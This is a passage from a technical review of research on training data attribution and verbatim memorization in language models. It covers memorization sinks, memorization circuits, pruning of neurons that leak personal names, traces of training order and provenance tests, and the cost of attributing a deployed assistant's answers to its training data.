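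The researchers tried to keep memorization separate from general ability during training, but this failed. They divided the MLP neurons into memorization neurons, which only the repeated stories updated, and general neurons, which only the other stories updated. The general neurons learn nothing from the repeated stories, so the model predicts new text less well than a normally trained one. Removing the memorization neurons still harms the model, and the harm grows as training continues.

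The second failure occurs because the memorization neurons remain active while the general neurons train. Suppose the correct output on ordinary text is 1, and the memorization neurons contribute 0.3. The general neurons learn to contribute only the remaining 0.7. Removing the memorization neurons therefore leaves an output of 0.7, whereas a model trained without those neurons would have learned to output 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network. Deleting the neuron that memorized an example does not give the same model as training without the example, so the effect of ablation can differ from the removal effect even when the right neuron is deleted.

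Their own method, Memorization Sinks, gives each text a regular set of neurons without cutting it off from the others:

1. Set aside 70% of the MLP neurons as shared neurons, which are active for every text.
2. Put the other 30% into a pool of sink neurons.
3. Give every text an identification number, which determines the part of the pool that is active when the model trains on it. In the main experiments this is 30% of the pool. Repetitions of a text have the same number and so use the same sinks.
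4. After training, remove all the sinks.

The shared neurons can learn general patterns from every text, but what they memorize about one text tends to fade as they train on others. That text's sinks keep what they have learned because they are switched off for most other texts. Since any particular sink is usually off, the shared neurons also can't come to depend on it.

In the experiment with children's stories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model. Its loss on the repeated stories was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, while the normally trained model's loss was close to zero. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on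 new ones, so a good deal of memorization remained in the shared neurons.

The method requires knowing which texts are copies of each other. It still worked when 10% of the copies were labeled with the wrong number, but much less well when 50% were. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether carefully designed prompts could still extract the memorized texts.

They also removed all the sinks together in every evaluation, so they did not test whether removing one text's sinks would leave the other memorized texts intact. There are far fewer sinks than texts, and if the numbers assign sinks at random, any two texts share about 30% of their sinks. The method can't be used on models that are already trained, because the sinks must be assigned from the start of training.

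### Starting a memorized text and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for separate circuits in GPT-Neo-125M for starting to reproduce a memorized text and for continuing it. From about 16 million passages of Wikipedia text, they selected 4,047 for which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the original text, which showed them the point where it was about to diverge.

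They found the circuit for starting by comparing such a prompt with a similar one from a passage the model had not memorized, after which it did predict the target token. They found the circuit for continuing by using the same prompt twice, followed once by the next token of the memorized text and once by the token the model rated most likely. They then ranked the connections with a gradient method and kept the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

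The starting circuit had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the total, and the continuing circuit had only 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also impaired continuing: the share of cases in which the model chose the memorized token fell from 97% to 12%, about as far as when the researchers replaced everything. The 14-edge continuing circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the starting task. Lasy and colleagues conclude that a circuit that can start memorized text can also continue it, but not the reverse. However, a continuing circuit with 141 edges reached 0.73 on the starting task, so some of the difference comes from size.

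The smallest circuit may have little to do with memorization. In one of the researchers' examples, the memorized text reads "is a Polish weightlifter." and continues with "He", while the model's preferred version reads "is a Polish weightlifter who" and continues with "competed". A few connections that carry the last token forward could account for most of this difference, because different words follow a full stop and "who" in any text. The researchers were also sceptical of a circuit with 14 edges. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt, both circuits performed very poorly.

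The circuits also affected text from other sources. Disrupting the 14-edge circuit lowered the model's accuracy on memorized code from 77.6% to 10.2%, and on memorized web pages from 90.5% to 4.5%. Using it to restore memorization worked less well, raising accuracy on web pages only from 5.2% to 23.8%. The circuit was found on Wikipedia text but also stops memorized code, so it is evidently not specific to one document. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger may start the retrieval of text stored across much of the network. If so, pruning for the smallest circuit would tend to find the trigger, and scoring training examples on its weights would do little to identify which document the model was retrieving.

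### Neurons linked to private names

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, used pruning to stop fine-tuned models from revealing people's names. They fine-tuned five open models of one to eight billion parameters on 5,000 records from each of three datasets: European court cases, Yelp reviews and synthetic texts containing personal details. They also trained a second model on the same records with invented names in place of the real ones.

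For each leaked record, they compared the first model's internal summary of the text with the second model's summary of a version that had placeholders for the names. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then repeated the calculation after giving both models the placeholder version, and preferred neurons that contributed more when the real name was present. Finally, they removed the neurons flagged in the most records.

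On the synthetic texts, Gemma-2-2B picked the right name from 50 candidates for 40.9% of the records. This fell to 8.6% after the researchers removed a selected 1.6% of its neurons, compared with 21.6% when they instead removed the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The selected neurons therefore matter more than random ones, but removing random neurons caused more than half as large a drop. The model's predictions on unseen text did not get worse. Results for other models were less favourable. On the Yelp reviews, removing only 0.8% of the smallest Llama model's neurons increased its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 55 times the original level.

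The researchers also let the models generate text freely and counted the training names in it. For Gemma, pruning reduced the count from 474 to 59, while random pruning left it at 489. But the share of generated names that were correct hardly changed, at 8.0% before pruning and 8.7% afterwards. These figures imply that the total number of names Gemma generated fell from around 5,900 to around 700. Much of the reduction may therefore come from the model writing fewer names of any kind. The test with 50 candidates is better evidence that it also lost information about particular people, since writing fewer names would not affect that result.

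The layers containing the neurons varied by dataset. In the two largest models, which have 32 layers, the first half of the network contained 57% and 74% of the selected neurons for the synthetic texts. For the court cases, the second half contained 78% and 67%. Shaaban and Elmahallawy conclude that memorized personal information has no fixed location in a network. A researcher who searched only the layers where an earlier study had found such information could miss most of it.

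This evidence concerns whole datasets, because the method chooses neurons flagged in many records. It therefore favours neurons that many names share and can't trace one name to one record. Pruning for people's names had little effect on how often the models revealed places and organisations, which suggests that the neurons are specific to a kind of information. The researchers counted a name as leaked only if the original model, before fine-tuning, did not also produce it. This rules out names the model could supply without having seen the records.

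### Continuations a model can guess

Most studies count a text as memorized if the model completes it exactly, even if the model could have guessed the ending. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tried to separate guessed endings from recalled ones, using Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. They examined texts for which the models reproduced 32 tokens exactly from the preceding 32. They classed a text as guessed if roughly half or more of its ending was predictable from its beginning, for example because it continued a pattern or repeated earlier words, and as recalled otherwise.

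They then trained image-recognition networks on the models' attention patterns. If the two classes involve different processing, these networks should tell them apart. With three classes (guessed, recalled and not memorized), the score for the worst class was 89.0%. An earlier division into four classes scored 64.7%. One of those four classes was for texts that a model seemed to memorize after seeing only a few copies, and the networks often confused it with the others.

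Dentan and colleagues argue that models may only appear to memorize texts after a few copies, because many such texts have near-copies in the data or follow templates that the earlier definition missed. Guessed texts depended more on the lower layers, while recalled texts depended more on interactions between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. A circuit search that mixed the two kinds of text might therefore find an average circuit that doesn't describe either kind.

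The high score is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. The researchers defined guessed texts partly by repetition, and repeated words produce diagonal lines in the attention patterns. The networks could recognize these lines without detecting anything about how the model chose the ending. A more direct test would be to train a model without the text and its near-copies, as Liu and colleagues did, and check whether it still produces the same ending.

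Guessing may have affected the other experiments too. The examples that Lasy and colleagues print are mostly openings of short biographies of athletes, which follow a template. The 105 texts from GPT2-XL include lists of zodiac signs and American presidents, the digits of pi, and the MIT software licence. These are too specific to guess from general knowledge of English, but the web contains many copies of each. OpenAI never released GPT2-XL's training data, so Chang, Thomason and Jia could not search it to find which documents the model learned these texts from.

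When the training data contains many copies of a text, finding the neurons that store it would not single out one copy. Memorization Sinks assigns all copies of a text to the same neurons. In an ordinary model, identical documents have identical gradients at the final weights, so any attribution score computed from the finished model is the same for each copy, whatever mask the researcher applies.

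## What trained weights retain about the order of training

Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, and later steps alter its effect. The final weights therefore depend on the order of the training examples as well as their content. A model with one weight is enough to show both this dependence and why the order is hard to recover.

Take the weight w from the example used to explain MAGIC, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to a target y at each training step:

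w becomes w + 0.5(y − w)

Training on a target of 1 and then on a target of 0 moves w to 0.5 and back to 0.25. Training on the same targets in the opposite order leaves w at 0 and then moves it to 0.5. The more recent example counts for more because each step halves whatever the weight already contains. After k later steps, the direct trace of an example with a target of 1 is

0.5 × 0.5ᵏ

which is about 0.0005 after ten steps. An example can also matter without leaving a direct trace. The target of 0 adds nothing to the weight, but skipping it in the first order would leave w at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

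Someone who knew that every target was 0 or 1 could read the whole order from the exact value of w. Targets of 1, 1 and 0 take the weight to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, and the digits after the point list the targets from last to first. But if the computer keeps only eight binary digits, only about the last eight targets can be recovered. And if targets can take any value, a weight of 0.25 could have come from a target of 1 followed by 0, or from a target of 0 followed by 0.5. Different training histories can produce the same weights, as in the earlier example of two datasets with identical weights and masks.

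### Where real networks differ

In a network with many weights, some traces fade faster than others. A later step with learning rate η multiplies an earlier change by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that change. This factor is always 0.5 in the one-weight model. If the loss is flat in that direction, h is 0 and the change stays, and if the loss curves downwards, the factor is above 1 and the change grows. A network can therefore keep the trace of a very early example if later data hardly affects the same combination of weights.

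The learning rate varies too. If the second step in the example moved w only a tenth of the way to its target, w would end at 0.45 after a 1 followed by a 0, and at 0.1 after a 0 followed by a 1. The earlier example would count for more. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the last examples do not necessarily affect the final weights most.

Earlier examples can also change the direction in which later ones push the weights, which is why MAGIC has to differentiate through the whole run. The optimizer adds further dependence on the past. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of one AdamW step on the loss for a text x into an exact sum:

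change in loss on x = −Φ · (Σ u_z + u_momentum + u_decay)

Here u_z is the part of the step that comes from training text z in the current batch. The momentum term carries over gradients from earlier batches, so a text continues to affect the weights for several steps after its own. The decay term shrinks every weight slightly. Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, which makes the sum exact. However, u_z also depends on the other texts, because AdamW's rescaling depends on their recent gradients.

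### How memorized text forms and fades

Eichin and colleagues used this sum to study memorization in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 32 memorized texts that occur more than five times in the training data with 32 that occur at most five times, and added two control groups of texts the model had not memorized. A text counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

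The public Pythia checkpoints lack the optimizer's internal state, so the researchers could not reconstruct the real training steps. Instead, they simulated a single step at each checkpoint on a batch that included the chosen texts, leaving out momentum and estimating the scaling from other data. The results describe what training on a text would have done at that point, and the sum is no longer exact for the original run.

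For frequent memorized texts, the update from a text and the gradient of its own loss had a cosine similarity, a measure of how well two directions agree, of 0.3 to 0.4 through most of training. The similarity was about 0.25 for rare memorized texts and 0.18 for the controls. Training on a memorized text was thus unusually effective at improving the prediction of that text.

From about step 256, updates from other data increasingly worked against the frequent memorized texts, especially in the lowest layers, while their average effect on the rare ones stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training constantly overwrites frequent texts, which stay memorized because they keep recurring in the training data, while rare texts depend on directions that other updates barely affect. In the one-weight model, the factor would be well below 1 for frequent texts and close to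 1 for rare ones. Selection may explain part of this difference, since a rare text that later training had overwritten would not count as memorized at the end.

Memorized texts already had a lower loss than the controls very early in training, after 256 steps for the frequent ones and 1,000 for the rare ones. The researchers take this as a sign that memorization starts early. But one pass over the training data takes about 99,000 steps, so even a text with five copies has about a 5% chance of appearing by step 1,000. The early difference for rare texts must come mostly from something other than exact copies. Near-copies may contribute, and some of the texts may be easy to predict.

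The researchers also added up each weight's contribution to memorizing the 64 texts and set the most important weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, removing 0.002% of the eligible weights stopped all the exact completions and raised the loss on control texts by less than 0.1. They chose the weights for all the texts together, so this method does not distinguish the weights used for one text from those used for another. In the same model, removing a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 texts intact. The head probably helps with retrieval in general, because removing it affected so many unrelated texts. Removing single heads did not have this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

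### Components that move during fine-tuning

Later training can also change which components perform a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B while fine-tuning the models on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun. They repeatedly searched for the circuit with Edge Pruning and measured how much each connection's causal effect had changed since fine-tuning began.

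The circuits changed substantially, even for the pronoun task, on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. In Mistral-7B, the measured change was about twice as large for attention as for MLPs when training on an induction task, and two and a half times as large when training on factual claims.

Some of this movement may come from the search method, since Edge Pruning finds somewhat different circuits even when the model stays the same. The researchers extracted circuits from two random samples of the same task and compared how these ranked the connections. For the induction task, the correlation was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLPs, so attention circuits vary more than MLP circuits even with fixed weights.

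A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty because it measures performance. Engineers sometimes locate the components responsible for a task and fine-tune only those, hoping not to change the model's other abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning 800 components from the original model's circuit with fine-tuning 800 random components in the same proportions of attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, both versions did better than fine-tuning the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Updating fewer components seems to have helped regardless of which ones were updated.

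The old circuit was somewhat more useful for choosing which components to update when the researchers made a model unlearn facts, which depend more on MLPs, than when they made it unlearn induction. Updating the located components reduced accuracy on a set of biology questions to 26.4%, compared with 28.4% for random components, and did slightly less damage to another task. For induction, the accuracies were 4.5% and 4.8%.

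When the researchers started again from the original model and used circuits found after ordinary fine-tuning to choose which components to update, the results on arithmetic were clearly better. This supports their explanation that the original circuit omits components the model will need later. The method is not yet practical, because it requires a complete fine-tuning run to identify which components to update.

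Later training can also cause attribution through pruning to miss a relevant example. Suppose a passage taught the model something through one attention head, and later training moved that function to a second head. A mask from the finished model would keep the second head, so an influence score restricted to that head could miss the passage, even if the mask is right about how the finished model works. Applying the mask to an early checkpoint would not help, because the second head was doing something else at the time.

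### A direction that tracks recency

Later training overwrites and moves what a model has learned, but the activations can still show roughly when the model learned it. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on questions and answers about a different group of people. They replaced every name with a random alias so the model could not recognize anyone from pretraining. After the last stage, they asked the model what each alias meant, a question it had not trained on, and averaged the activations for each stage's aliases.

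The six averages, projected onto a plane, fell nearly on a straight line in the order of training. Four fine-tuning runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines. The plane's main axis came from the difference between the first and last stages, which favours putting those two at opposite ends but does not force the four stages between them into order. An axis based only on the difference between the fifth and sixth stages also ordered all six correctly, though axes based on neighbouring early stages misplaced a few stages.

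A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. Stages closer together were harder to tell apart. In a version with only two stages, the researchers then fine-tuned the model to say which stage an alias came from, and it was right for about 80% of new aliases.

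The researchers trained the model a seventh time, on the data from one earlier stage. The average for that stage moved to the most recent end of the line, so the direction does not record when the model first saw something. It does not record only the latest exposure either. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5 moved its average further towards the recent end. After 30 more passes on a shuffled mixture of all six datasets, the model had seen every group equally recently, but the averages were still in their original order. The probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

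Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the signal persists because gradient descent does not remove differences that have no effect on the loss. That would fit the flat directions, in which earlier changes do not fade. They also checked whether the probe was only detecting stronger activations or more confident predictions. Matching the two groups on such statistics reduced the probe's accuracy at some positions in the text, but the statistics did not explain most of it. When the model trained on the mixture from the start, the probe did no better than guessing, which rules out a hidden difference between the groups of people as the explanation.

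The experiments used templated facts and models of at most eight billion parameters, and every training stage was fine-tuning. The parallel lines suggest that the direction already exists in the pretrained model, but nobody has used it to recover the order of pretraining data. Training the probe also requires many aliases whose training stage is known.

### Recognizing a model by its training order

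The order of pretraining data leaves a signal that a developer with a record of that order can measure. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a manuscript on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.

The developer samples passages from the original training data and records the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text that came later in their training, so a model derived from the developer's should show a positive correlation.

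The test works because developers usually shuffle their training data. If the suspect model is unrelated to the training run, the recorded order is one random shuffle among many, and any other shuffle should fit the probabilities just as well. If the developer makes 999 new shuffles and calculates the correlation for each, the true order will give the highest of the 1,000 correlations in one of every 1,000 tests of unrelated models, on average. This holds whatever the passages contain, and even if the suspect model trained on the same passages in a different order. In practice, the developer doesn't need to make the new shuffles, because a standard formula for rank correlations gives the p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least that high by chance.

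Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the hardest cases were small Pythia derivatives that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so heavy fine-tuning can hide the signal while considerably damaging the model. The researchers also subtracted an unrelated model's probabilities to correct for some passages being easier to predict than others, which cut the number of passages needed to about a tenth.

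The test also exposed an apparent error in the labelling of a public Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model was supposedly trained on data without duplicates, but it showed no correlation with the order of that dataset and a strong correlation with the order of the version that includes duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The order of the first pass over the data was still detectable in an OLMo model after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). In a related OLMo model, it was detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, though that test needed four times as much text and gave weaker evidence (p < 10⁻⁴).

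A developer who has only text from the suspect model needs a different test. One option is to count how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each training batch, then correlate these counts with the order of the batches. The researchers say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest it often takes more. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell below 0.05 only with 1.28 million, so the test can't identify the model behind a few social media posts.

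The other option needs much less text but more computation. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the same data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to reach an approximate p-value below 0.001 from 320 tokens.

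Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried this on OLMo 2, using three public checkpoints that differed only in the order of their final 50 billion training tokens, a small part of the total. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.006 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the seven-billion one. The values varied widely because each test had only two models for comparison, but the difference in order was often enough to tell the models' text apart. In the tests with tiny models, this method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

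### Why order hardly affects exact memorization

An earlier study of the same model family seems to contradict these results. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced the models in *Pythia*, expected a model to memorize more of the text it saw late in training. They tested the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, again counting a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. The number of memorized sequences in each batch of 512 fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well. Because that distribution describes independent events that happen at a constant rate, they concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

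Both findings can hold because they come from different measurements. Exact completion requires the model to choose the right token 32 times in a row. A slight increase in a passage's probability from recent training will usually leave the model's first choice unchanged at every position. The provenance test uses the probabilities themselves, so it can add up changes far too small to affect any completion.

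The comparison with a Poisson distribution would also miss a small trend, because it uses only how often each count occurs, not when. A steady rise in memorization would appear only as a slightly wider spread of counts. If the model memorized 1% of its sequences, an average of 5.12 per batch, and this rate rose by 2% over training, the rise would add less than 0.001 to a variance of about 5, too little to see on a plot. But with about 146 million training sequences, the second half would contain around 7,300 more memorized sequences than the first, six times the standard deviation expected from chance. Biderman and colleagues' result therefore rules out a large effect of order on exact memorization, but not a small one.

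Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text at the start of training, so that the developer can notice unwanted memorization before the run is finished. They point out that putting it there does not prevent the memorization.

### Identifying a run and identifying an example

The correlations in the provenance tests were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation this small can be overwhelming evidence about a training run and nearly useless for a single passage. For a small correlation ρ across n passages, the distance from zero in standard errors is about

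ρ√n

With ρ = 0.01 and a million passages, this is 10, which practically rules out chance. But someone who used the same probabilities to guess which of two passages the model saw later would be right only about 50.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the accuracy to only about 53%.

Leaving any one passage out of the test would change the correlation by a few millionths at most. The developer would still reach the same verdict about the suspect model, so the verdict is no evidence that the passage affected the model. The developer must also supply the training order, since the test can confirm a recorded order but not reconstruct an unknown one from the weights.

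Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar gap in a much easier setting. In a separate two-stage experiment, they used the same people in both stages but asked different questions about them in each, so a probe could identify the stage only from the individual question. The probe's accuracy was about 60%, compared with over 90% for distinguishing groups of people from the first and last of six stages. After further training on mixed data, the signal for individual questions disappeared, although the signal for groups of people had survived the same treatment. Even a perfect probe would show only when the model had trained on a question, not how much that question had contributed to any later answer.

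## Attribution for deployed models

Most attribution research studies models that complete short prompts. A deployed assistant receives much more text than the user's question, and its developer has usually trained it in several stages. If an assistant says the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Austria, the mistake may come from its training data or from a web page it retrieved. An auditor has to determine which before scoring any training examples.

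### What else shaped the answer

| Influence on the answer | What to record |
|---|---|
| The question and earlier messages | The exact tokens the model received, since the application may have shortened or summarized the conversation |
| System instructions | The full text that the developer or application placed before the conversation |
| Retrieved documents | A copy of each passage, since web pages change |
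| Tool results | Every call the model made and what came back |
| Random sampling | The sampling settings, the random seed and the probability of each token |
| Training | The version of the weights, and the data and objective of every training stage |

With these records, the auditor can rerun the model and change one thing at a time. If deleting a retrieved page lowers the probability of "Austria" from 0.9 to 0.01, the page supplied the answer. Training data can then explain why the model relies on the pages it receives, but a search for training texts about the orchestra would miss the cause. If deleting the page changes nothing, the page may still have mattered, because an earlier message may have contained the same mistake. The auditor therefore needs to delete the page and the message together as well. A tool call needs a separate analysis because the model wrote the search query that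 retrieved the page.

Assistants usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so training examples can explain why "Austria" was as probable as it was, but not why one particular draw produced it. The sampling settings also affect that probability. Suppose the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.7, "Austria" 0.2 and "Switzerland" 0.1. A temperature of 0.5, which makes sampling less random, squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so "Austria" falls to about 0.07.

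The quantity to attribute is therefore the log-probability of the recorded answer:

g = log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + …

Here c is everything the model received, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. For a long answer, the auditor should usually keep only the terms for the disputed words. Otherwise the scores reflect the style of the answer as well as the mistake.

Some complaints concern a behaviour, such as flattery, that has no fixed wording. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can handle such cases. The user generates several replies to the same prompt, and another model rates how strongly each reply shows the behaviour. The library weights the replies' log-probabilities by these ratings, then looks for training examples that influence the result.

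*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open assistant. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens, a middle stage used 34 billion, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, used 1.6 billion. Post-training data is only 0.03% of the total, but it can strongly affect how the model answers.

Post-training combines several objectives. The model imitates example answers, learns to prefer the better of two answers, and earns rewards for answers that a program can check. An auditor has to compute the gradient for each training example from the objective used in that example's stage. If the auditor scored a rejected answer as though the model had learned to imitate it, the score would probably have the wrong sign. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote, so the developer has to save those answers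 and their rewards as well as the prompts.

### Exact matches in open training data

For an open model with published data, a text search is the quickest way to begin. OLMoTrace takes a reply and highlights the parts that occur word for word in the model's training data, which in this case means 3.2 billion documents. It relies on an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that begins there. If the training data consisted only of "a rose is a rose", the sorted list would be:

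1. a rose
2. a rose is a rose
3. is a rose
4. rose
5. rose is a rose

To find the longest match for the beginning of "a rose was", the program finds where the phrase would belong in the list, between entries 2 and 3. One of these two neighbours must contain the longest match, here "a rose" from entry 2. Finding a place among 4.6 trillion sorted positions takes only about 42 comparisons. OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the reply in parallel.

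It then drops matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those that are long or contain rare words, with the number of matches capped at 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents, then uses BM25 to rank all the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues tested the search on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, and it took 4.46 seconds per reply on a machine without a GPU, though the index needs large, fast disks.

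Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret a retrieved document as a cause of the reply or as evidence that the reply is true. They suggest that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but their evaluation measured relevance, not influence. In one of their examples, the model solves a competition problem, and OLMoTrace finds one line of the calculation in the post-training data. We cannot determine from the match whether the model recalled that line or worked it out.

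Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. OLMoTrace did better than a method called HST on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

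Most of the matched text may also lie outside the part of the output that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so the 1% figure doesn't show that the model copies them less often.

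### Standing in for a closed model

An outsider who can't obtain a model's weights can train a substitute, called a proxy, and compute attribution scores on it. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when the outsider has all the training data. They computed TRAK scores on various proxies and compared them with the results of retraining the target model on 50 random subsets of the data.

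| Target model | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Tiny GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Network without convolutions | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Matching the target's architecture mattered more than matching its size. For the image classifier ResNet-9, a proxy with 1.5% of its parameters gave much better scores than the larger ResNet-18, which has a different architecture. Access to the target's outputs added little. Training the GPT-2 proxies to imitate those outputs made the proxies' outputs more similar to the target's but changed the LDS by less than 0.004.

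They also computed scores with a GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the fine-tuning data. These scores had an LDS of 0.18, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.16. Even networks with random weights gave scores better than chance. Skipping fine-tuning saves computation, but a model that hasn't trained on the data can't contain any trace of what a particular training run learned from it, so its scores must reflect which texts tend to help with which others.

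Such scores do well on the LDS because it tests predictions about retrained models in general, a limitation that Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out. A proxy can therefore support claims about models with a given design and training data, but not about why a particular deployed assistant gave a particular answer. The experiments were also small, with at most 5,000 training examples for each target.

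### What it costs to score a large corpus

A developer has the weights and the data, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gradient-based methods need a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computation as training on all the data once more. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how fast their software does this on four H200 GPUs. Using a compressed version of EK-FAC, the software processed 84 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for a model with seven billion parameters, and 5.6 per second for one with 110 billion.

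At those speeds, scoring OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would take the four GPUs 3.4 years for the smaller model and 51 years for the larger one. With 1,000 GPUs and perfect scaling, it would take about 5 and 74 days, respectively. These are rough extrapolations from a test on 512 sequences, but they suggest that it would be practical for a large developer to score the data once, though not to repeat the process for every complaint.

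The developer can store the gradients to avoid repeated passes, but this takes a lot of space. *LoRIF* compares the options for GPT2-small, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing the gradients | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, storing compressed gradients | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
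| LoRIF, high-quality setting | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, compact setting | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

LoRIF saves space by approximating each layer's gradient as the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, a gradient with 100 rows and 100 columns is stored as 200 numbers instead of 10,000. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the best LoRIF setting used 1,335 GiB and took 14 minutes to process 1,000 queries. If both figures grew in proportion to the number of documents, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would require more than a petabyte, and 1,000 queries would take about eight days. Nobody has shown that the scores would be accurate at that scale. *LoRIF* leaves pretraining data to future work, and the largest retraining test in *STRIDE* used a model trained on 18.2 billion tokens, less than half a percent of OLMo's data.

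The developer computes and stores the training gradients once for each version of the model. Each query then needs its own gradient, which takes little compute, and a comparison with every stored gradient. In the GPT2-small test, reading the gradients from disk took 96% of LoGRA's time. Several queries can share one reading, so answering 1,000 complaints together takes much less time than answering them one by one. Without stored gradients, every new batch requires another pass over the training data. Bergson supports both approaches. Its streaming mode needs little storage and no compression, but the user has to choose the queries before the pass begins.

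The compute MAGIC needs grows fastest with the number of queries, but the methods that take less compute to reuse are less accurate. When Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates the same calculation using a few checkpoints, scored 0.39, EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar scored 0.18.

Another way to reduce the computation is to train a small model to predict the scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a text encoder with 68 million parameters to imitate the gradient-based rankings of a language model with four billion. The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGRA did on the language model. A separate test, on a smaller model, was to find 66 toxic conversations among 10,000. The encoder was almost as accurate as LESS, a gradient method, and took about six minutes including its own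 training, compared with 80 for LESS. However, it performed much worse on kinds of text it had not been trained on. Since it learns from gradient scores, it presumably also reproduces their errors.

### Fine-tuned models as a narrower case

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and whoever does the fine-tuning can save checkpoints and repeat the run. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing 10% at random. This is good evidence that the selected tokens mattered as a group, but the experiment measured average performance on a test, not the effect on a single answer.

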